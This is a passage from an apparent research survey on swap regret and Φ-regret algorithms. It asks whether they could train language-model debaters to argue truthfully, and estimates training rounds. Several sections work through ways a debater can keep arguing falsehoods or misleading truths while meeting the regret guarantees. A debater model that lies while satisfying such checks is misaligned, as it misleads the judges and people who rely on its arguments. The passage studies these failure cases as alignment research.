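$$\frac1T\sum_t \langle \phi(x_t) - x_t,\, f_t\rangle = \frac1T\sum_t \langle \phi(x_t) - \phi_t(x_t),\, f_t\rangle .$$

The right-hand side is the external regret of the algorithm in step 1, so any bound on that regret also bounds the left-hand side. Blum and Mansour use a version of this method with advisers, and Chen and colleagues use one with mixtures of replacement rules.

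With multiplicative weights in step 1, the number of rounds is proportional to $(\log|\Phi|)/\varepsilon^2$. Here $\log|\Phi|$ is $\log N$ for the constant rules, about $2\log N$ for the single redirections and $N\log N$ for all swap functions. *Comparator-Adaptive Φ-Regret* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives one algorithm that covers the whole range. Against a rule that changes only $m$ of the $N$ actions, its regret falls to $\varepsilon$ after about $m(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds.

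Step 2 needs only an approximate answer, which can be found even when $N$ is huge. *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2024) uses the same construction as for fixed sets with many points. The learner starts from any strategy, applies the mixture repeatedly, and plays the average of the first $L$ results, which adds at most $1/L$ to the regret. The learner must be able to apply the rules but never has to list the actions.

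### Linear swap regret

Restricted sets of rules help most when actions have parts. Suppose an argument consists of $d$ yes-or-no choices, such as whether to cite each of $d$ documents, and each choice contributes separately to the reward. The $2^d$ arguments are then the corners of a $d$-dimensional cube, and the expected reward depends only on the probability of "yes" for each choice.

A linear rule computes each new probability as a weighted sum of the old ones plus a constant. Linear swap regret is the regret against all such rules that turn every valid strategy into another valid one. With $d$ probabilities, a rule has $d(d+1)$ coefficients, or 90,300 when $d = 300$. If the actions are an unstructured list, every swap function is linear in their $N$ probabilities, so allowing only linear rules doesn't make the problem easier.

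Linear rules can't respond to combinations of choices. Suppose a debater cites document A, document B, both or neither, each equally often, and always concludes "no". The judge rewards only the conclusion, and the right one is "yes" when the debater has cited exactly one document and "no" otherwise. The debater earns 1/2 on average. A rule that makes "yes" more likely when the argument cites A gains in the rounds with A alone and loses just as much in the rounds with both. Linear swap regret is therefore zero, although the rule "conclude yes if you cited exactly one" would have earned 1 every time.

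The first efficient algorithm for general convex sets, from 2025, needed about $d^8/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) reduces the total regret to order $d\sqrt T$, which means about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. With $d = 300$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and constants of 1, the number of rounds falls from $3\times10^{22}$ to 36 million. The paper also proves that for some sets no learner can do better than order $d\sqrt T$ in runs longer than about $d^4$ rounds.

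Their algorithm avoids step 1 of the recipe, because learning over all linear rules is computationally intractable for general sets. It uses a method that Andrey Bernstein and Nahum Shimkin introduced in 2015. The learner keeps a real record, which adds up the tables $f_t\otimes x_t$ (every coordinate of the rewards times every coordinate of the play). It also keeps an ideal record, built from imaginary rounds in which a player gives a best response to known rewards. No linear rule can gain anything on the ideal record. Let $U$ be the real record minus the ideal one. In each round, the learner does the following:

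1. It solves a zero-sum game in which it picks $x$ to make $\langle U, f\otimes x\rangle$ small and an imaginary opponent picks $f$ to make it large. Call the solutions $x_t$ and $f_t^*$.
2. It plays $x_t$, sees the actual rewards and updates the real record.
3. It adds $f_t^*$, paired with the best response to $f_t^*$, to the ideal record.

Since $x_t$ protects against every $f$, the new real entry has a product with $U$ of at most the value of the game. Since $f_t^*$ protects against every $x$, the new ideal entry has a product of at least that value. The change in $U$ therefore never has a positive component along $U$, so by Pythagoras's theorem the length of $U$ grows no faster than $\sqrt T$. The average gap between the records shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, and linear swap regret shrinks with it. But the method first requires a change of coordinates, which may be slow for sets that lack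 an explicit description.

Regret can fall faster when every player uses the same kind of algorithm. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (Pollatos and Marchesi, 2026) proves that total linear swap regret in self-play grows like $T^{1/3}$ when linear inequalities describe the strategies. For extensive-form games the bound is of order $n^2M^4\log T$, where $n$ is the number of players and $M$ is the largest number of final moves in any player's plans. For two players with 20 situations and three moves in each, $M$ can be 60. If the constants are 1, reaching an average regret of 0.05 then takes about 25 billion rounds by this bound and 1.4 million by the $d\sqrt T$ bound. The new bound requires fewer rounds only when the target is below around 0.000002, and it doesn't apply to a debater whose opponent learns differently.

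Low linear swap regret can also require deception. In a signalling game that Pollatos and Marchesi discuss, a good or bad student sends one of two signals to a professor, who accepts only the signal that the mediator recommended to the good type. A bad student who looks only at their own recommendation gains nothing by switching signals. But a linear rule can use the recommendation meant for the good type, and imitating that type raises the student's average payoff from 3.5 to 5. A student who passes up this gain therefore doesn't have low linear swap regret.

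### Polynomial rules

A rule of degree 2 can also use products of two choices. If $a$ is 1 when the argument cites A and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is defined the same way for B, then $a + b - 2ab$ is 1 only when the argument cites exactly one of them. A degree-2 rule would therefore have corrected the debater in the citation example.

Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability*, treat all families of this kind together. They fix a list of features $m(x)$, such as all products of up to two choices, and allow every valid rule of the form $\phi(x) = K\,m(x) + c$. The dimension $k$ of the family is the number of coefficients in $K$ and $c$. A learner can reach a regret of $\varepsilon$ in $\mathrm{poly}(k)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, and for every $k$ there is a problem where any learner needs at least

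$$\min\left\{\frac{\sqrt k}{4},\ \exp\bigl(\Omega(\varepsilon^{-1/6})\bigr)\right\}$$

rounds. At high accuracy, the cost therefore has to grow with some power of the dimension. With 300 choices, the dimension is 90,300 for linear rules, 13.5 million for degree 2 and 1.35 billion for degree 3.

Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a similar scale, based on how many of the old choices a rule may look at. Before setting each new choice, the rule may look at up to $k$ old ones, one at a time. Setting $k = 1$ gives the linear rules, and $k = d$ gives every swap function. The number of rounds is $d^{O(k)}/\varepsilon^2$. The learner must be free to randomise over whole arguments. If it can only randomise each choice independently, minimising regret is PPAD-hard even against degree-2 rules.

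A guarantee against remapping rules of any fixed degree misses some profitable remappings. For example, a debater with three documents might cite all eight combinations equally often and always conclude "no", when "yes" was right whenever it cited an odd number. No degree-2 rule gains anything here, and the same holds for rules of degree $k$ when there are $k+1$ documents.

### Profile swap regret

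Profile swap regret addresses a different question, whether an opponent can steer the learner. It applies to polytope games, in which each player picks a point in a polytope. If the learner plays $x_t$ and the opponent plays $y_t$ in round $t$, the average of $x_t\otimes y_t$ over all rounds summarizes the run. Many histories can produce the same average. For each way of splitting it into parts, in which the learner plays some $x$ against some $y$, the learner would have gained some total amount by best-responding to $y$ in every part. Profile swap regret is the smallest such total over all the splits.

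Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that profile swap regret vanishes exactly when no opponent, whatever its payoffs, can do better in the long run than its commitment value. They also give an efficient algorithm that brings the summary within order $1/\sqrt T$ of one with no profile swap regret. A learner can therefore keep this distance small even though measuring it for a given summary is NP-hard. Response-based approachability controls profile and linear swap regret at once. Anagnostides and colleagues extend it to cover polynomial rules as well, but leave open when each round of the extended version is efficient.

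Resistance to manipulation still leaves room for plain errors. In an example adapted from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, a debater answers two yes-or-no questions per round and earns half a point for each answer that the judge favours:

| Quarter of the run | Debater answers | Judge favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 2 | yes, no | yes, no |
| 3 | no, yes | no, yes |
| 4 | no, no | yes, yes |

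Swap regret is 0.25, because replacing "no, no" with "yes, yes" would gain a full point in a quarter of the rounds, but profile swap regret is zero. When the judge favoured "yes, yes", the debater answered "yes, yes" half the time and "no, no" the other half. In the summary, this looks the same as an even mix of "yes, no" and "no, yes", and each of those answers is a best response to the rounds that the split assigns to it. So a debater that no one can manipulate may give two wrong answers, for no reward, in a quarter of all rounds. A degree-2 rule would detect the mistake, so low profile swap regret doesn't imply low regret against polynomials.

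### Convex losses and calibrated forecasts

Structure in the rewards can make even full swap regret practical to minimize. For the earlier example of convex losses on a line, average swap regret falls like $1/\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* also shows that this rate is nearly the best possible, because any learner who predicts the median of fair coin tosses has average swap regret of at least order $1/\sqrt T$.

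It is difficult to choose how finely to divide the interval. If the best prediction is certain, rounding it to a grid adds too much regret unless the grid has about $\sqrt T$ points. If outcomes are noisy, the grid should be coarse, because a grid of $m$ points leaves about $T/m$ rounds for each point, and chance differences between the points add up to a regret of about $\sqrt{Tm}$. Using grids of several sizes at once solves this, with fine grids where the likely outcomes are close together and coarse ones where they are spread out.

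This setting includes calibrated forecasting. If the forecaster in the earlier example said "70%" on 100 days and it rained on 40 of them, saying "40%" instead would have lowered the total squared error by exactly

$$100\times(0.7-0.4)^2 = 9 .$$

The same holds for every number the forecaster uses, so swap regret under squared error equals the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. If a debater only reports probabilities, and a judge later learns the answers and scores the reports by squared error, low swap regret enforces one kind of honesty, namely calibration. But small lies add little regret because the gap is squared. Keeping the typical gap to one percentage point requires a swap regret of 0.0001, which takes about $10^8$ rounds at the general rate, ignoring constants and logarithms. Earlier work has a better rate for squared error, with total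 regret of about $T^{1/3}$, which reduces this to about $10^6$ rounds. Calibration doesn't make forecasts informative, since someone who says "40%" every day in a place where it rains on 40% of days is perfectly calibrated.

A learner that best-responds to calibrated forecasts of its rewards has no swap regret, a result that goes back to Foster and Vohra. This doesn't make the problem easier with $2^{300}$ arguments, because the forecasts would have to cover the reward of every argument.

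### Three rules for honesty

For honesty, $\Phi$ could be tiny. Assume that every argument has a negation, that negating twice gives back the original, and that exactly one of the two is true. Let $\Phi$ contain three rules:

- Change nothing.
- Correct: replace every falsehood with its negation and leave truths alone.
- Corrupt: replace every truth with its negation and leave falsehoods alone.

The correcting rule changes half of all arguments, so Hait and colleagues' general bound would charge about $N/2$ times $\log N$ for it. But a learner that considers only these three rules pays only for $\log 3$. With the bound of $2\sqrt{(\ln 3)/T}$ for multiplicative weights, it needs $4(\ln 3)/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, however many arguments exist:

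| Regret $\varepsilon$ | Rounds | Most falsehoods at a judge margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,800 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 44,000 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 4.4 million | 1% |

The fixed point is also simple. If the learner gives weight $c$ to correcting and $b$ to corrupting, then within each pair it must argue the truth with probability $c/(b+c)$. It can choose the pair in any way, for instance by letting a language model write an argument and then deciding whether to negate it. Multiplicative weights makes this probability

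$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta(C-B)}},$$

where $C$ and $B$ are the total rewards that the correcting and corrupting rules would have earned so far, and $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Suppose the judge always gives a truth 0.1 more than its negation. Then $C - B$ grows by 0.1 per round. In a run of 4.4 million rounds, $\eta$ is 0.0005. The learner lies half the time at first, but in under 1% of rounds after the first 100,000. In total it lies in about 14,000 rounds, or 0.3% of the run. If the judge instead gives the falsehood 0.1 more, the same algorithm tells the truth in only 0.3% of rounds.

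The feedback is also manageable, because the learner only needs scores for the argument it made and that argument's negation. This takes two debates per round instead of $N$.

### What the rules require and what they miss

Someone has to supply a procedure that negates an argument and a label that identifies the true one. But a developer who can tell whether each argument is true before the debater uses it can block the falsehoods directly, without any regret minimisation. Labels added later to a sample of arguments could still help to check a finished policy, except on falsehoods that fool both the labeller and the judge. The correcting rule would leave such a falsehood alone because its label is "true", and the corrupting rule would replace it with a truth that the judge scores lower.

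The negation can also be a poor substitute for the best true answer. In the example with easy and hard questions, the false answer earned 0.2 on hard questions and a true answer with a quotation earned 0.9. A bare denial of the false answer might earn only 0.1. In that case, a debater that lies on every hard question has no regret against the three rules, although its swap regret is 0.35. Similarly, if one of ten claims in a long argument is false, a debater that negates the whole argument says only that at least one claim is wrong, and few judges would reward that.

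The correcting rule applies to all falsehoods at once, so gains and losses can cancel. If negating falsehoods about medicine would gain 0.3 and negating equally common ones about law would lose 0.3, the debater can keep lying about both. Rules that choose separately for each of 1,000 topics would prevent this case. There are $3^{1000}$ such rules, so the number of rounds grows 1,000-fold, to 1.8 million for a regret of 0.05.

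The correcting and corrupting rules don't fix misleading truths. "No study has found that this drug causes harm" is true if no one has studied the drug, so the correcting rule would leave it unchanged and the corrupting rule would replace it with a falsehood. The rules also miss selective quotation and insinuating questions, which have no truth value to label. A developer could add a rule such as "supply the missing context", and the number of rounds would barely change, since even 1,000 single rules need only about six times as many rounds as three. But each new rule requires a procedure that recognises the fault and writes the better argument, and a judge who rewards the result.

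## What would it take to train a text-generating policy this way?

To train a language model with any of these algorithms, a developer must first decide what counts as one action. This choice determines what a swap function can replace, how many rounds learning takes and which rewards the learner must receive.

### What is one action?

Research on training language models usually treats the whole response as one action, mainly because the reward arrives only once the text is complete (*Back to Basics*, 2024). *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) notes that each token (a word or part of a word) could be an action instead, with the prompt and all earlier tokens as the current state, but treats the whole response as the more useful unit.

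Single tokens would be a poor unit for swap regret. A rule such as "whenever you wrote 'no', write 'yes'" corrects some false statements but makes some true ones false. A rule that also depended on the preceding text would have to cover about as many situations as there are texts.

Suppose the question is whether an inspector warned a ferry company before an accident. The passage contains a warning letter from May, but the debater argues that the inspector first wrote in June, after the accident. The judge scores this argument 0.5 and would have scored a quotation from the letter 0.8.

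| One action is | What the debater played | A possible replacement rule | Rounds the rule affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact text | The 200 words it wrote | "Instead of these 200 words, write those" | This one, if the text never recurs |
| A whole policy | Version 17 of the model | "Whenever you used version 17, use version 23" | Every round that used version 17 |
| A class of arguments with the same meaning | "The first warning came in June" | "Whenever you argued that, argue that he warned them in May" | Every round with that argument, however worded |

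**Exact texts.** If every question is new and the debater writes about the question, no text has a noticeable probability in more than one round. A swap function can then pick the best possible reply for each round separately, and swap regret becomes

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\max_j f_t[j]-\sum_i x_t[i]\,f_t[i]\Bigr).$$

This regret is zero only if the policy always writes the text the judge scores highest. If quoting the letter scores 0.8 and some other text, perhaps a more flattering one, would have scored 1, the regret is still 0.2.

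A useless debater can even score better on this measure than a useful one. Suppose that each question has its own two relevant texts, and a fair coin decides which one earns 1. All other texts earn 0. A debater that picks one of the two wins half the time and has a swap regret of about 1/2. A debater that always writes the same irrelevant sentence never wins, but its swap regret is at most $1/T$, because any fixed replacement for that sentence wins at most once. Exact texts are therefore a sensible unit only when the same question recurs many times. TreeSwap's guarantee also holds for new questions, but only because its learners choose their distributions before they see the question.

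If the action is a whole policy, as in the neural-network games that Dagan and colleagues consider, the learner picks a version of the model before the question arrives. The swap function depends only on which version the learner picked, not on the question or the argument, so a correction that applies only to some questions must come from the replacement version.

Suppose a tenth of the questions resemble the one about the ferry. Version 17 earns 0.5 on these and 0.9 on the rest, for an average of 0.86. Version 23 earns 0.8 on these and 0.85 on the rest, for an average of 0.845. Replacing version 17 with version 23 would correct the falsehoods but lower the average reward, so version 17 has no regret towards version 23. It has regret only if some available version corrects the ferry answers and loses less reward elsewhere than it gains on them. The strength of a guarantee over policies therefore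 depends on which policies the set includes.

A developer could instead sort the possible arguments about the ferry into, say, ten classes. The learner picks a class, and a fixed language model writes a text in that class. The learner learns quickly because it has only ten actions to choose from.

The guarantee is coarse, however, because the reward of a class is what the writing model's typical text would earn. The class "he warned them in May" might earn 0.8 with the right quotation but only 0.4 with clumsy wording, and at 0.4 the learner would abandon this class even though it is true. A class can also mix truth and falsehood. "There was no formal warning" might be true if the May letter was informal and false if it wasn't, and a swap function has to treat both versions alike. Someone must also define the classes and check that the texts belong to them.

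### Why the replacement rule must depend on the question

Classes that describe one question can't be reused for other questions, so the classes have to be general, such as "affirm the claim" and "deny the claim". But whether an affirmation is true depends on the question.

Suppose that the claim is true in half of the debates, and that the judge gives 0.8 to a true argument and 0.5 to a false one. A debater that always affirms averages 0.65. Always denying would also average 0.65, so the debater has no swap regret, even though it argues a falsehood half the time and the judge's margin is 0.3. The rule "deny whenever the claim is false" would earn 0.8, a gain of 0.15, but no swap function over these two classes can express it. The bound $\varepsilon/\gamma$ on the share of falsehoods therefore doesn't apply.

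Including the question in the argument would give the argument a fixed truth value. But each new question would then create a new action, the same problem as with exact texts.

The better solution is to compare the learner with rules that depend on both the question and the action. Researchers call regret against these rules contextual swap regret, though their definitions allow different sets of rules. The most demanding version allows a separate swap function for every question. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* achieves this by running a separate learner for each context. If one question takes 2,300 rounds, a thousand questions take 2.3 million. This method also gives no guarantee for a question that never recurs.

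*Pseudonorm Approachability and Applications to Regret Minimization* (2023) also has a separate rule for each context and, like Fujii, adds deviations in which the player acts as if it were in a different context. Its learner sees the loss of every action in every context after each round. A debater trained this way would find out, after one debate about a ferry, how every argument would have done on every other question.

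A more practical definition limits how the rule may use the question. In *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025), the replacement depends on the action taken and on what some policy from a fixed collection suggests for the current context. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) uses a similar idea for forecasts. For each number the forecaster gives, the forecaster's squared error on the rounds with that forecast must be nearly as low as that of any model in a chosen family. If the family contains only constant forecasts, this is ordinary swap regret.

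Blum and Mansour's method extends to such rules. Each class of arguments keeps its own adviser, but the adviser now chooses among $P$ policies that each map a question to a recommended class. In each round, the learner sees the question, collects the advisers' recommendations, and finds a distribution over classes that those recommendations leave unchanged. The original proof still works, even if no question repeats, with $\log P$ in place of $\log N$ for each adviser. For ten classes and a million policies, reaching a regret of 0.1 takes about $10\times 13.8/0.1^2$, or 14,000 rounds, if the constant in the bound is 1.

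The difficulty is now in choosing the policies. The comparison reveals a false answer about the ferry only if one of the million policies would have recommended a better one. If they all make the same mistake as the debater, the debater can have no regret and still be wrong every time.

### How many rounds for text?

Consider one question that comes up repeatedly, with answers of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are $50{,}000^{1000}$ possible texts, or about $10^{4699}$, so

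$$\ln N = 1000\times\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10{,}820 .$$

With full-information feedback, multiplicative weights has a standard bound of $\sqrt{(\ln N)/(2M)}$ on average external regret after $M$ rounds. This guarantees an average external regret of at most 0.1 after $10{,}820/0.02$, or about 541,000, rounds.

TreeSwap's swap regret is at most $\delta + 1/d$ after $M^d$ rounds, where $\delta$ is the external regret that each learner reaches in $M$ rounds. For a total of 0.5, three levels are the best choice. They contribute 1/3, which leaves 1/6 for $\delta$. Then $M$ is $18\ln N$, or about 195,000, and the run takes about $7\times10^{15}$ rounds. At a million debates per second, that is roughly 230 years. For a total of 0.1, the best choice is 11 levels with $M$ at about 65 million, which gives about $10^{86}$ rounds. (The earlier table of estimates used a looser bound for multiplicative weights,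 which would make $M$ eight times as large.)

The next table compares the three units. The policy is a network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each, and each setting of the parameters counts as one action. The swap regret figures use TreeSwap for texts and policies, and Blum and Mansour's method with a constant of 1 for the ten classes.

| One action is | $\ln N$ | External regret 0.1 | Swap regret 0.5 | Swap regret 0.1 |
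|---|---|---|---|---|
| A text of 1,000 tokens | 10,820 | 541,000 | $7\times10^{15}$ | $10^{86}$ |
| A setting of the network | $1.1\times10^{10}$ | $6\times10^{11}$ | $8\times10^{33}$ | $10^{152}$ |
| One of ten classes | 2.3 | 115 | 92 | 2,300 |

Blum and Mansour's method needs more rounds than there are actions, so it would need more than $10^{4699}$ rounds when the actions are texts. For ten classes, TreeSwap would be the impractical method, because it would need about $2\times10^{43}$ rounds to reach a swap regret of 0.1, even with the best number of levels, 13.

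Shortening the answers to 100 tokens would divide $\ln N$ by ten, but the count would still be too high, at about $7\times10^{12}$ for a swap regret of 0.5 and about $10^{75}$ for 0.1.

Starting from a pretrained model helps more, because $\ln(1/p)$ replaces $\ln N$, where $p$ is the starting probability of the replacement text. If each token of that text has a probability of about 1/2 given the tokens before it, $\ln(1/p)$ is about 693. For replacements at least this likely, reaching a swap regret of 0.5 takes about $2\times10^{12}$ rounds, and reaching 0.1 takes about $7\times10^{72}$.

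Buzaglo and colleagues give the grammatically correct sentences as an example of their hidden set of good actions. For long texts, this set is far too large for their bound to help. Even if a writer had only two sensible choices for each token, there would be $2^{1000}$ good texts of 1,000 tokens, or about $10^{301}$. The number of rounds grows with the cube of the number of good texts, so it would exceed $10^{900}$.

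All these figures are upper bounds on the number of rounds needed, and the known lower bounds are far smaller. If the unknown constants were 1, at an accuracy of 0.1 the external-regret lower bound of order $(\log N)/\varepsilon^2$ would be about 1.1 million rounds, and Peng and Rubinstein's lower bound of $2^{\Omega(1/\varepsilon)}$ would be about 1,000. So the true requirement for texts of 1,000 tokens could be between about a million rounds, which might be feasible, and $10^{86}$, which isn't. No one has found an algorithm near the lower end or proved that none exists.

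### What if the learner sees only one reward per round?

The figures above assume that the learner sees the reward of every action after each round. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary training as a bandit problem, in which each possible response is an action and the model sees a reward only for the responses it samples.

If rewards can be arbitrary, even low external regret then takes about $N$ rounds, as mentioned earlier. If one text earns 1 and all the others earn 0, for example, each failure rules out just one text. For swap regret, Dagan and colleagues cite a lower bound of order $(N\log N)/\varepsilon^2$. The best earlier algorithms needed about $N$ times as many rounds as that, and their own BanditTreeSwap needs

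$$N\left(\frac{\log N}{\varepsilon}\right)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}.$$

For a fixed $\varepsilon$, this is within a power of $\log N$ of the minimum.

BanditTreeSwap uses the same tree as TreeSwap but spends $N$ rounds at each leaf instead of one, which gives the learners enough samples to estimate the rewards of all the actions. In each round, it picks one of the $d$ levels at random, plays an action from that level's learner, and gives the reward to that learner alone. Dagan and colleagues prove the result for an adversary that fixes its rewards in advance and say that the technique extends easily to one that adapts.

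With texts as actions, even the minimum number of rounds is above $10^{4699}$. With ten classes, a developer can avoid this by having the model write one text per class and the judge score all ten. The 2,300 rounds then require 23,000 scored texts, plus some more to average out noise in the judge's scores.

Bandit feedback is also manageable for a small number of classes when the learner reads the question first. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2026), from November, gives an algorithm whose total external regret against the best of $P$ policies is of order

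$$\sqrt{N T\log(2P)}\;\log(2NT).$$

With ten classes, a million policies and a constant of 1, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 5 million rounds. The algorithm needs an exact optimisation oracle, questions drawn independently from a distribution that the learner can sample, and losses fixed before play. It doesn't control swap regret. The number of actions still appears under the square root, so the algorithm can't handle whole texts either.

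### Rewards that add up

Bandit learning can avoid the factor $N$ if the reward has a simple structure. In a combinatorial bandit, an action is a choice of up to $m$ elements from a set of $d$, and the reward is the sum of the chosen elements' rewards. The learner sees only the total. For example, when choosing a route through a road network, the elements are roads and the total is the travel time.

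Kontogiannis, Pollatos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits*, give the first algorithm for this setting whose swap regret depends only on the logarithm of the number of actions. Over $T$ rounds, the total is at most

$$\frac{45\,T\log(d\log T)}{\log T}.$$

Like TreeSwap, the algorithm runs several lazy learners at different speeds and plays their average. The new part is that it estimates the reward of each element from total rewards, much as a shopper with enough receipts could work out the price of each item even if the receipts showed only totals. It makes one set of estimates from the actions it played and gives them to all the learners. The estimates are reliable only if the choices vary enough, so each learner reserves a small share of its play for a set of combinations that together cover all the elements.

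In the example for linear swap regret, where a debater chooses which of 300 documents to cite, the judge's reward would have to be a sum of separate amounts, one for each document cited. Suppose the May letter has no date, and a postal log shows when it arrived. Citing the letter alone might earn 0.3 and the log alone 0.1, but citing both proves the point and earns 0.8, where a sum would give 0.4. A win-or-lose verdict fits a sum even less well. If either of two documents is enough to win, a sum would give the debater two wins for citing both.

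The assumption is even less plausible for tokens. A text of 1,000 tokens is a choice of 1,000 elements from 50 million possible pairs of a position and a token. Each token would have to add a fixed amount to the reward, whatever the other tokens were. But adding "not" to "the inspector did warn them" changes the value of the whole sentence.

A developer could make the assumption true by having the judge score each document separately and adding up the scores. The judge could then no longer penalise a selection that misleads as a whole, such as ten accurate quotations that leave out the one that matters.

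The constants are a problem too. With 300 documents, the upper bound stays above 1, the highest possible average regret, for more than $10^{230}$ rounds. The bound could be far from tight. Kontogiannis and colleagues also use earlier work on extensive-form games to derive a lower bound, showing that regret can't fall much faster than the upper bound in runs of up to $\exp(\Omega(d^{1/14}))$ rounds. But if the hidden constant in the exponent is 1 and $d$ is 300, that result covers runs of only four rounds.

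Their guarantee also requires the adversary to fix its rewards in advance, which a learning opponent doesn't do. And it covers only swap functions chosen without knowing which actions the learner will draw, whereas BanditTreeSwap's guarantee also covers the best swap function chosen afterwards. This second limit matters little for honesty, since a rule that replaces falsehoods with truths doesn't depend on the draws.

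### An easy environment

Actual fine-tuning can be much faster than these bounds suggest. Hu and colleagues trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single mathematics problem. In each round, the model wrote one response and received a reward of 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. In one set of runs, the share of correct answers rose from about 10% to nearly 100% within about 200 rounds.

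The $10^{4699}$ possible texts hardly mattered. The model already solved the problem one time in ten, so it didn't have to search for a correct text. The correct answer never changed. The model's responses also weren't independent arms, because an update that makes one correct solution more likely also makes similar ones more likely.

Swap regret is automatically low in this situation. Even if the model had failed in all of the first 200 rounds and succeeded in every later round, no replacement could have added more than 200 to its total reward, so its average swap regret after 2,000 rounds would be at most 0.1. A debate is harder because the opponent learns too, so a winning argument may stop winning. The experiment therefore shows that a model can reach low swap regret quickly when a fixed set of answers always earns the maximum reward, which is the case where low external regret would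 have been enough.

### Running TreeSwap on language models

Suppose a developer wanted to run TreeSwap anyway, with the three levels that a swap regret of 0.5 requires for texts of 1,000 tokens. The run would involve three models that learn at very different speeds:

| Model | Debates between updates | Debates between restarts | Fresh starts in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | $4\times10^{10}$ | No restarts | 1 |
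| Middle | 195,000 | $4\times10^{10}$ | 195,000 |
| Fast | 1 | 195,000 | $4\times10^{10}$ |

For a swap regret of 0.1, there would be 11 models.

TreeSwap's restarts are unusual in a training run, since developers normally continue from the latest weights. Each fresh learner has to do nearly as well as the best fixed action in its own block of rounds. A model that kept its old weights might spend much of the block unlearning what had worked earlier, and the proof doesn't allow for that. Restarting from the same pretrained model each time would be fine, because that model is the learner's starting distribution.

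The developer also has to set the number of levels and the block lengths before the run begins, based on its planned length. Kontogiannis and colleagues show that their algorithm can avoid this with the standard trick of restarting with a run twice as long whenever the time runs out.

In every round, the policy is a mixture of the three models. To play it, the developer picks one model at random and has it write the whole text. Averaging the models' weights or picking a model at random for each token would produce a different policy, with no guarantee. For example, suppose a mixture has two equally likely models, one that always writes "yes, certainly" and one that always writes "no, never". Picking a model for each token would produce "yes, never" a quarter of the time, although neither model ever writes that.

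The deployed policy must also be a mixture, because the guarantee applies to the average over all rounds. Saving every version would mean keeping $7\times10^{15}$ copies of the fast model. In practice, it would be enough to pick 1,000 rounds at random before the run starts, save the three models in use in each, and choose one of the 3,000 saved models at random for each debate. The share of falsehoods would typically be within 2 percentage points of the share in the full run, provided the questions and opponents are similar to those in the run.

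### A base learner with a proven guarantee

TreeSwap's theorem first requires a learner with proven low external regret, and this is the requirement current methods are furthest from meeting. Multiplicative weights has such a proof but needs a weight for every possible text. Gradient training of a language model has no comparable proof.

Existing results for neural networks cover much simpler cases. *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) proves that online gradient descent has low external regret for fully connected networks, compared with the best network whose parameters are close to the starting ones. The theorem requires the loss to be convex in the network's output. It doesn't apply to a language model, because the expected reward is neither convex nor concave in the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities.

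The networks also have to be extremely wide. For the class of networks to fit any outputs on $k$ different inputs, the theorem requires a width that grows like $k^{36}$. For ten inputs, that is $10^{36}$ units per layer, before counting several other large factors.

An experiment by Hu and colleagues gives a reason to doubt that ordinary fine-tuning would satisfy such a theorem. They changed the rewards for correct and wrong answers from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change any kind of regret, since the learner and every alternative lose the same amount. Yet training diverged, and the share of correct answers on test problems dropped drastically. A learner with a guarantee for any rewards in a bounded range would have to work with both versions.

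Another option is to train a network to act as the online learner. The network reads the losses of all actions in past rounds and outputs a distribution over actions for the next round. It is trained to minimize its regret over many simulated histories. Park and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, study what the simplest such network, a single layer of attention, could learn. Attention is the mechanism by which language models combine information from different parts of their input.

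For external regret, they find a setting of the weights at which the layer adds up the past losses $\ell_s$ and outputs

$$x_t = \mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(-k\sum_{s<t}\ell_s\Bigr),$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities in proportion to their exponentials. This is multiplicative weights. With random losses and squared regret as the training objective, the gradient is zero at this setting for some $k$ of about $1/\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors.

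For swap regret, Park and Ozdaglar use several attention heads in parallel. Each head acts as one of Blum and Mansour's advisers, and a final step finds the distribution that the combined recommendations leave unchanged. The gradient is also zero at this setting, so training could stop there, but they don't prove that it would get there from a typical start, or that no other setting has lower regret.

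This network needs the loss of every action in every past round as input, and an adviser for every action. Its actions therefore can't be whole texts, but they could be ten classes of arguments. With so few actions, a developer could equally well run Blum and Mansour's algorithm directly and use the language model only to write the text.

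## How close do trained language models come?

No one has proved that a deployed language model has low swap regret. Researchers have measured related properties, mostly in small or older models. The most thorough measurements concern calibration.

### Calibration and local loss optimality

A forecaster scored by squared error has no swap regret exactly when its forecasts are calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to predictors trained on *proper* losses, which are lowest on average when the forecaster reports the true probability. Squared error is proper, and so is cross-entropy, the loss developers use to pretrain language models. Cross-entropy equals minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text.

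A swap function for forecasts replaces every forecast of $v$ with $\kappa(v)$. If the forecasts are calibrated, $v$ is the true frequency whenever the forecast is $v$, so no swap can lower a proper loss. If they aren't calibrated, replacing each forecast with the true frequency for that forecast lowers the loss. A predictor is therefore perfectly calibrated if and only if no swap function lowers its loss.

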